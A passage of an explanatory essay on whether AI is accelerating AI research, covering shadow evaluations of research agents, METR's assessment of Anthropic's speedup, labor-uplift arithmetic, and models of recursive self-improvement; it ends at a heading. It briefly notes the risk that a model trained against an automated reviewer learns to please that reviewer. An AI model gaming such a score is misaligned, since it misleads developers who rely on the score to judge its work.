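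If the two people worked forty hours each, the agents had ten times as long. The agents cost about $22.50 an hour, much less than researchers, so a company could easily afford the extra time. The more serious problem is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents' methods scored very well in a small setting, but the research was meant to learn something that holds outside it.

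Anthropic calls the project open-ended because the agents designed every experiment themselves. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it with the coding benchmarks as an automatically verifiable task, because the agents could track their progress with an automatic score.

### Shadow evaluations

To find out how agents do when no such score exists, Kirgis and colleagues devised what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good research paper that isn't yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The original researchers, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's attempt as if they were reviewing it for a leading conference.

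They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resembles the data it is suited to. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, further credit for experiments and full internet access.

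The original authors rejected both attempts. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper about personas got a 2 and the one about tables got a 1. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. He called this "a huge leap".

Both agents started with sensible ideas, close to those the authors had first tried, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although their own final reviews still recommended rejection. When a reviewing program found a basic flaw, the agents usually added a caveat to the paper and continued in the same direction.

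The engineering went much better. The agents debugged rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced every result. Of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents also didn't cheat. They dropped exciting claims when the evidence contradicted those claims, and a few of their minor findings interested the authors.

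This is the best public evidence that AI is still poor at open-ended research, but it covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. It also isn't clear how a human researcher would have done under the same conditions, because the original authors had months and nobody gave another specialist the same question and six days. Conference reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted ones would have been rejected in a second round. But different reviewers seem unlikely to have accepted these two papers, given how low the scores were and how specific the criticisms were.

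Another limitation is the age of the models. Opus 4.8 was no longer among the best by December. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model or set of tools. But both systems date from around the middle of the year, and nobody has yet published a repeat with current ones.

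Kirgis and colleagues also admit that they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on such research. If most of that progress comes from improving well-defined scores, AI could take over most of the work without ever writing a good conference paper.

### The analogy with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel thinks this will happen, and that AI's progress in mathematics already shows how. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026, an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. He attributes such results to the models' enormous persistence and superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighboring fields.

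Toby Ord objects that proof is only one part of mathematics, and sees very little evidence so far that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields". Patel accepts this, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter.

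His main example is the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them had already worked with attention, its most important component. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks somebody could have put the pieces together two years earlier. That may be true, but it is much easier to see in hindsight which pieces belonged together. An AI searching in 2015 would also have come up with many combinations that didn't work, and it would have had to test them to rule them out.

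The strength of the analogy therefore depends a lot on how hard it is to test results. Once a proof is in a formal language, a program can check every step, and the answer doesn't depend on luck. Ordinary mathematical writing takes more effort to check, but even there a single sign error was enough to make OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts in October, a day after releasing them. It revised fourteen others the same day.

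An AI experiment is slower. One test in the persona project took nine hours on three graphics processors, so an agent with only those three could run just sixteen such tests in six days. A large company has far more chips, but many of its experiments are also much bigger.

The results are also noisy. Suppose an AI tests 1,000 changes, of which 20 help. If the test detects 80% of the good ones and wrongly approves 5% of the rest, it will approve 16 good changes and 49 useless ones. Testing those 65 again with new random starting points leaves about 13 good changes and two or three useless ones. Noise is therefore manageable when the tests take little compute, which supports Patel's view.

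However, repeating small tests doesn't show whether a change will work in a large model, and the weak-to-strong project failed when it moved from one to the other. Unlike a computer-checked proof, which stays correct however it is used, a training method needs a final test in a large training run, and even a rich company can do only a few of those.

Partial progress is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. A change that makes training 1% more efficient is useful by itself, and a company can combine many such changes, whereas a proof fails if one step is missing. Patel's analogy is therefore strong for making code faster or finding small gains in efficiency, which are a large part of the work. It is weaker for changes that help only at great scale, and for qualities such as good judgment that no program can score reliably.

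### Whether research taste is a separate barrier

If testing is expensive, researchers need research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing. Anthropic suggests that taste may be just another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. But the company also says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce it.

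There are some signs that AI can come up with research ideas. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, people credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. Others still complained about the agents' judgment. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

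The failures in the shadow evaluations also suggest that taste is a collection of skills, some of which AI already has. Reviewing programs found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But the reviews mixed fatal faults with many minor complaints, and the agents couldn't tell which were fatal, so they treated them all alike. Ending with half the budget unspent looks even less like a deep limitation, since better instructions or training might well fix it.

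If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their scores to train better AI researchers. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the outside reviewing tools had also recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. A model trained to satisfy that tool would learn to write papers the tool rates highly.

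Research taste will probably improve more slowly than coding. A model that fixes a bug can find out within minutes whether the fix worked. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then the outcome depends on many other decisions. But companies have records of how past projects turned out, like the sessions Anthropic used for its 129 detours, and these could provide some of the missing feedback.

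AI can also make up for poor research taste by trying more ideas. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works and only one in fifty of an AI's, the AI needs ten times as many experiments to get the same number of successes. That is practical for tests that take a few minutes on one chip, but not for experiments that use a large part of a company's computing power, so good human researchers will be hardest to replace on those large experiments.

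On current evidence, research taste looks more like a skill AI can improve than a fixed barrier, but most of the measured improvement is in small decisions within a project. People chose the research question in both Anthropic's weak-to-strong project and the shadow evaluations, so neither tested whether AI can pick a problem worth solving.

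## How much AI is already speeding up AI progress

In late 2026, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. METR reached this conclusion after eleven weeks with the company's internal data. The size of the speedup is uncertain, and AI's share of it is even more uncertain.

A company's engineers can contribute many times as much code as in 2024 while its AI progress is only twice as fast, because some of the gain is lost at each step. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so faster coding raises total output by less. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so progress on algorithms speeds up less than the researchers' own work does. And better models come from more training compute as well as better algorithms, and faster coding doesn't supply that compute.

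### From code to researchers' output

Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much survives the first step in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). He started from the eightfold increase in code that Anthropic reported for the spring, and used a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = C^β × O^(1 − β)

Y is a researcher's total output, C is the amount of code and O is everything else, such as planning experiments. β is the share of working time that went into code before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values people tell him are reasonable. If code increases eightfold and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by the square root of eight, about 2.8. This multiplier is the labor uplift, the factor by which AI increases a researcher's effective work.

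The result hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less of their time coding and more on other work. To have produced eight times as much code, they would have needed AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, and their output would rise 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, they would code nearly all day. AI would then have made coding only about four times as fast, and output would rise about threefold.

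It matters more whether the new code is as useful as the old. AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most, and when Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also take more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and a similar excess at Anthropic would lower the uplift to about two. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool Kwa's colleagues made that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

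On the other hand, Kwa's calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. He settles on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One commenter on his post objected that, in their experience, AI lets people test more product ideas, but people still find good ones about as often as before.

### From researchers' output to better models

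A researcher who works 2.5 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. In a simple model where labor and computing power matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of each. With the same chips, 2.5 times the labor improves algorithms about 1.6 times as fast. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who suggests that labor matters slightly more than computing power, which would raise the figure to about 1.7.

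Better algorithms then combine with more training compute to give effective compute, which is the product of the two. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), for example, twice the compute with algorithms that need half as much for the same performance counts as a fourfold advance. If algorithms improve *a* times as fast as before, and compute grows at its old rate, the overall pace changes by a factor of:

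s = 1 + w(a − 1)

Here w is the share of earlier growth, measured in doublings, that came from algorithms. If w is one half, algorithms that improve 1.6 times as fast make overall progress 1.3 times as fast. So eight times as much code yields 2.5 times the researcher output, 1.6 times the algorithmic progress and 1.3 times the progress in capabilities.

Anthropic reported roughly the same thing in April 2026. It said the acceleration it could attribute to AI was "well short of" a doubling and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment.

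Applying the same steps to the third quarter's 45-fold increase in code gives an overall speedup of about 1.8. But the 45-fold figure may not be comparable with the eightfold one, and Kwa's estimate is insensitive to his assumptions only when the increase is close to 7.4-fold, the e² in his title. Measuring the models is a better way to find out how much progress has sped up.

### METR's assessment

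METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to estimate how much AI is speeding up AI progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

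METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. Anthropic could also decline requests, and midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not surprise them either.

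### How the capability index works

The main public evidence on how much AI is already speeding up AI progress is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, so models released years apart can be compared.

Epoch AI explained the principle when it built a mathematics index to match this scale. It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is:

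p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers. Easy questions separate the older models and hard ones the newer models, and models that have attempted both kinds connect the two ends of the scale. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

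According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user's reanalysis, METR's chart shows recent Claude models gaining about 29 points a year. Dividing that rate by METR's estimate of the speedup gives about 15 points a year before October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis with other methodological choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
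| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| An earlier estimate by Anthropic, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and Brinsa points out that it leaves out METR's choice of which models to include. The second row is wide because nobody knows whether a point near 180 represents as much extra ability as a point near 130. That depends on how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, and METR found that most alternative assumptions about this fit the data about equally well.

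METR offers two explanations for why the figure is much lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case including those models hides part of a real acceleration.

### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR called the 80% estimate substantially uncertain and said it had no decisive evidence about AI's role. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

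The interviews suggest that AI could speed up progress by making experiments quicker to implement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

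Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup AI had caused. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that appears in the published report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", as dprkay noticed.

### What readers can and cannot check

Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the removed material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

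Readers can partly check the benchmark argument, because METR published the index scores and people have already fitted their own lines to them, but they can't check the 80% figure. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR will also want access to AI companies in future, and admits that criticizing redactions could put that access at risk.

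An episode from August suggests how much the withheld material can matter. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the speedup could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

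Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling of the rate of progress as "dramatic" acceleration if AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares, the company said it "may imminently meet" this standard. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version. If AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.8, Anthropic is slightly short of a doubling caused entirely by AI, but METR's uncertainty is far larger than that gap.

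### How much faster researchers would have to be working

Cotra works backward from a doubling of overall progress to the labor uplift that would cause it. Since compute is growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms, so they must improve more than twice as fast. They must improve three times as fast if they used to provide half of the growth in effective compute, or 2.5 times as fast if they provided two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

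She then assumes, as in the simple model above, that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so improving algorithms twice as fast takes four times the labor, and three times as fast takes nine times.

The same calculation gives very different answers across the range of speedups that METR considers possible. The table assumes that AI labor caused all of each speedup.

| Overall pace | Labor uplift needed if algorithms gave half of earlier growth | If they gave two thirds |
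|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.8 times | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 times | 9 | 6.3 |
| 3 times | 25 | 16 |

These figures are for the start of an acceleration. Keeping up the faster pace takes more help from AI, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. In the past, as ideas became harder to find, companies compensated by hiring more people and buying more chips. A company that makes two years' progress in one reaches the second year's harder problems with only one year's growth in staff and chips, and AI has to make up the difference. Cotra therefore thinks the labor uplift at Anthropic may now be about ten, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

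Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a researcher being able to think, read and type at ten times the normal speed, living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Giving each researcher a team of ten would usually achieve less, because ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done.

Anthropic's employees report an uplift of about 12, which she finds striking. But the table shows that METR's range is compatible with anything from about two to 25, so the employees' answer was likely to fit. It also came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treats them as very loose evidence. If these employees overestimate their uplift by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's early trial did, the actual figure is about eight.

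METR had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey in a May 2026 review of an earlier risk report, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the employees who reported a fourfold gain in the spring had been asked, and how long they had spent answering. In its own survey of AI use, METR asked about speed and the value of the work separately, because people can become many times faster at tasks that aren't worth much.

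Kwa's and Cotra's results are compatible if uplift grew from about 2.5 in the spring to about ten in October. That would be a very rapid rise, but the code figures also jumped over the summer. It would also mean that AI can't have caused most of the acceleration at first, because an uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, and new algorithms take months to reach a finished model. If models were improving nearly twice as fast by early 2026, something else was contributing, which agrees with METR's view of late 2025. dprkay suggests instead that the acceleration was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently.

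### More compute or more people

The simplest alternative explanation is that Anthropic began training its models with more compute. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since said that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An upper bound doesn't show how fast training compute was growing, so outsiders still depend on METR for that.

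If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, algorithms would improve faster even without any help from AI.

Hiring could have contributed too. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities grows by 50% to 100% a year. But steady growth in staff was already part of the earlier trend, so hiring explains an acceleration only if the hiring sped up or the new people were unusually good.

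### Reasoning models

A more serious rival explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared several curves for the growth of AI capabilities. On three of its four measures, it got the best predictions by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

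OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled around the time it introduced reasoning models in 2024. nostalgebraist, in the continuing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), observes that Anthropic's models did not speed up this way until late 2025, when their rate of progress also doubled. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024. Each company doubled its pace once, and the overall frontier has not sped up twice, so Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reasoning training later.

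This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, and why Anthropic's progress sped up before AI could have given its researchers much help. It also implies that the acceleration should fade, because a company can't keep increasing the share of compute it uses for reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027 for that reason.

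There is no sign yet that AI is speeding up AI progress. Anthropic has an unreleased model that scores 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model (Lifland, 2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform*). A commenter there calculated that the score is close to what the recent trend predicts. At 29 points a year, the gap between the two models is nearly three months of progress.

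Reasoning training plausibly caused much of the change in late 2025. It is a less convincing explanation for why progress has stayed so fast a year later, and part of METR's evidence on that point is redacted.

### The choice of models and the baseline

The estimate also depends on which models METR compares. Including unreleased models makes a lasting change in pace look more likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos Preview was a single leap, with the same pace before and after it. He rejects this explanation once unreleased models are included.

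A jump and a steeper trend could both be real. When dprkay fits a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new trend line, the new slope is 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raises the ratio to 1.69. Both figures are lower than METR's 1.9 but still indicate a substantial acceleration.

Some of the increase could also be a return to a normal pace, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, as METR acknowledges. This explanation is hard to separate from nostalgebraist's, since a company that adopts an important method late will also progress slowly and then quickly.

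### Tuning to benchmarks, and a check from OpenAI

Anthropic's scores could also be rising because its models are improving mainly at the kinds of questions in the benchmarks. METR lists this as one reason its estimate may be too high. The questions all have answers that a computer or a person can easily grade, and Anthropic's models already do so well on many of the benchmarks that their scores can't rise much further.

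Pretraining loss is much harder to inflate in this way. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that teaches it to solve problems. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's figures for models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to those figures. The logarithm of perplexity, an equivalent measure, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

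This is good evidence that progress at a second company has sped up, and that reinforcement learning wasn't the cause, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on it. But the evidence doesn't show that AI was the cause, because OpenAI could have used more compute for pretraining or put more code into the training data, and either would lower the loss on this kind of text.

The sevenfold change also doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are getting more capable seven times as fast. GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss therefore doesn't capture a large part of progress. The capability index includes that part but is easier to inflate.

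Kaplan (2026) has now published both measures, loss and index score, for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's unreleased model from November has a markedly lower loss and a higher index score. This combination is hard to explain by benchmark tuning or reasoning training alone.

Counting new discoveries would avoid both kinds of score. According to METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms in August 2026 to see whether language models had sped them up. Public records are a poor guide to AI research itself because the leading companies keep many of their best algorithms secret.

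## Whether the feedback would sustain itself

For the feedback to cause an intelligence explosion, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even without more chips or staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration. Current estimates put the feedback near the strength this requires, but they are so uncertain that the actual strength could be well above or below that level.

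### The simplest model

If AI does all of a company's research and the number of chips is fixed, better software gets more research out of the same chips. For example, if a new model does the same work with half the computation, the company can run twice as many copies of it. But improvements get harder to find, because researchers use up the easy ideas first.

Let A be the level of the software, measured by the total amount of research that went into it. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when A doubles once, so efficiency is proportional to A^r. With the chips fixed, the research that AI does each month is proportional to efficiency, and that research is what raises A:

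dA/dt = cA^r, so A grows at the rate (dA/dt)/A = cA^(r − 1)

The constant c sets the starting pace. If r is 1, the growth rate stays the same and progress is exponential. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
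|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 17 hours | Just under 2 years |

At r = 2, the doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so their total never exceeds 24 months, however many there are. At r = 1.2, the limit is about 7.7 years. In theory, the software would become infinitely good when the limit is reached. At r = 0.8, there is no such limit on the total time, and the software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

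Economists usually write this model with two parameters. The first, λ, allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles what they find. The second, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns parameter is λ/β, so the feedback accelerates if λ is larger than β. Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is also above 1 when λ is larger than β.

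### Why no real process reaches infinity

In an equation, endless doublings can fit into two years, but during each doubling a company has to find an improvement, build it into a model and use that model to work on the next improvement. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that the curve can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks toward zero.

At r = 2, the fourth doubling would take only six weeks. Yet a large training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A company can shorten the cycle by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far this can go. If the generation time stayed at three months, there would be four generations a year, so the total improvement in a year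 would be finite, however large each step was.

Progress could still be faster than exponential. If software doubled once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on, it would have doubled 1,023 times after ten years, but it would never become infinite. Kurzweil's double exponential for the price of computing has this shape. Ord points out that the usual equation, with A raised to a fixed power, allows nothing between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity on a definite date.

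Software must also have limits, since no program can do useful work without computation. A model with r above 1 can still be accurate for a long time before such limits matter, just as exponential growth describes bacteria well until they start to run out of food.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from historical growth rates. If AI software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles in a year divided by the number of times research effort doubles.

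Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. It concluded that software was probably improving fast enough for the feedback to overcome diminishing returns. Later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues, gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates a very similar quantity at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

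Much of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates. They assume research effort triples each year, because staff and chips have both grown at about that rate. The last column below applies their assumption to each estimate.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
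| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. Reasoning training has contributed a lot since 2024, so an estimate that covers only pretraining probably understates r. The estimates that cover all training stages should be more relevant, but they are the hardest to make because companies have published little about the compute they have used since 2024. Headcounts are a rough measure too, since they include people who do no research.

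Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI took over all research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. In the simple model, the pace is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite. If it rose tenfold in 18 months, it would become infinite only two months later, so r could not stay constant for much longer than their calculation assumes.

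### Chips for experiments

The simple model treats research as nothing but labor, although researchers also need computing power for experiments. Let L be labor and E computing power for experiments, both equal to 1 today. If they matter equally, a standard way to combine them is:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, and the substitution exponent, ρ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into the square-root rule that Kwa and Cotra use for their estimates of Anthropic's speedup. The more negative ρ is, the less extra labor can make up for a shortage of chips. This is how much output rises if labor increases and the chips stay the same:

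| Labor multiplied by | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 2 | 32 | No limit |

If ρ is −1, even an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers could only double research output, and there would be no explosion. If ρ is −0.2, they could raise output 32-fold before the lack of chips stopped them, which might produce many years' worth of progress in a short time.

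Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the exponent from prices. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company should shift its spending a lot if it can easily swap one for the other, but not if it needs them in fixed proportions. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that staff and chips have grown at similar rates, so there are few examples of one growing without the other. Today's speedups don't help much either, because with ten times the labor, which is about what Cotra thinks AI now gives Anthropic, exponents of −0.2 and zero predict nearly the same output.

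The answer also depends on how large experiments have to be. If researchers can keep testing most ideas on small models, a fixed number of chips will support plenty of experiments. But if a model ten times as large needs tests ten times as large, the same chips will support only a tenth as many. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do it.

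Cunningham and colleagues, who include economists from METR and Epoch AI, suggest that AI companies settle the question with an experiment. A company would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive. Varying AI labor instead of human labor would be cheaper and could be more informative, because AI labor could be increased a hundredfold. As the table shows, an increase that large clearly separates the possible exponents, whereas doubling a team produces nearly the same result whatever the exponent is. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both, but their answers would have to be extremely precise to distinguish a gain of 1.3 from one of 1.4.

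### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

If research output depended only on the amount of labor, enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per chip. An explosion requires both to improve quickly.

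Greater efficiency isn't enough by itself, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't do. With Tadepalli's estimate of how well one task can make up for another, unlimited AI labor would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. Learning more tasks isn't enough either, because the supply of chips limits how much work AI can do. If a company had 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 100, its research couldn't exceed the work of 200 people until the software became more efficient, even if AI learned every task.

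Each kind of progress has its own r, and both have to be above 1. The 1.07 figure is for efficiency. For capability, Tadepalli estimates 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do a fixed fraction of the tasks it couldn't do before.

An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them. The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms become more efficient. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where they improve most slowly, while one occurs in 85% of the fifth where they improve fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model combined.

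The 49% is probably too high an estimate of the chance of a real explosion, because the model leaves out chips for experiments and training. The capability figure may also be too high, because it relies on METR's tasks, which are mostly easy to check.

Ord also separates efficiency from intelligence, but calls the standard model an efficiency explosion or "labour explosion" and considers it a lower bound, since AI could also make itself more intelligent. This does not contradict Tadepalli. The standard model begins when AI can already do research as well as people, so any further intelligence would add to the explosion. Tadepalli begins with today's AI, which can't yet do every task, so its lack of capability holds it back.

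### How strong the feedback is now

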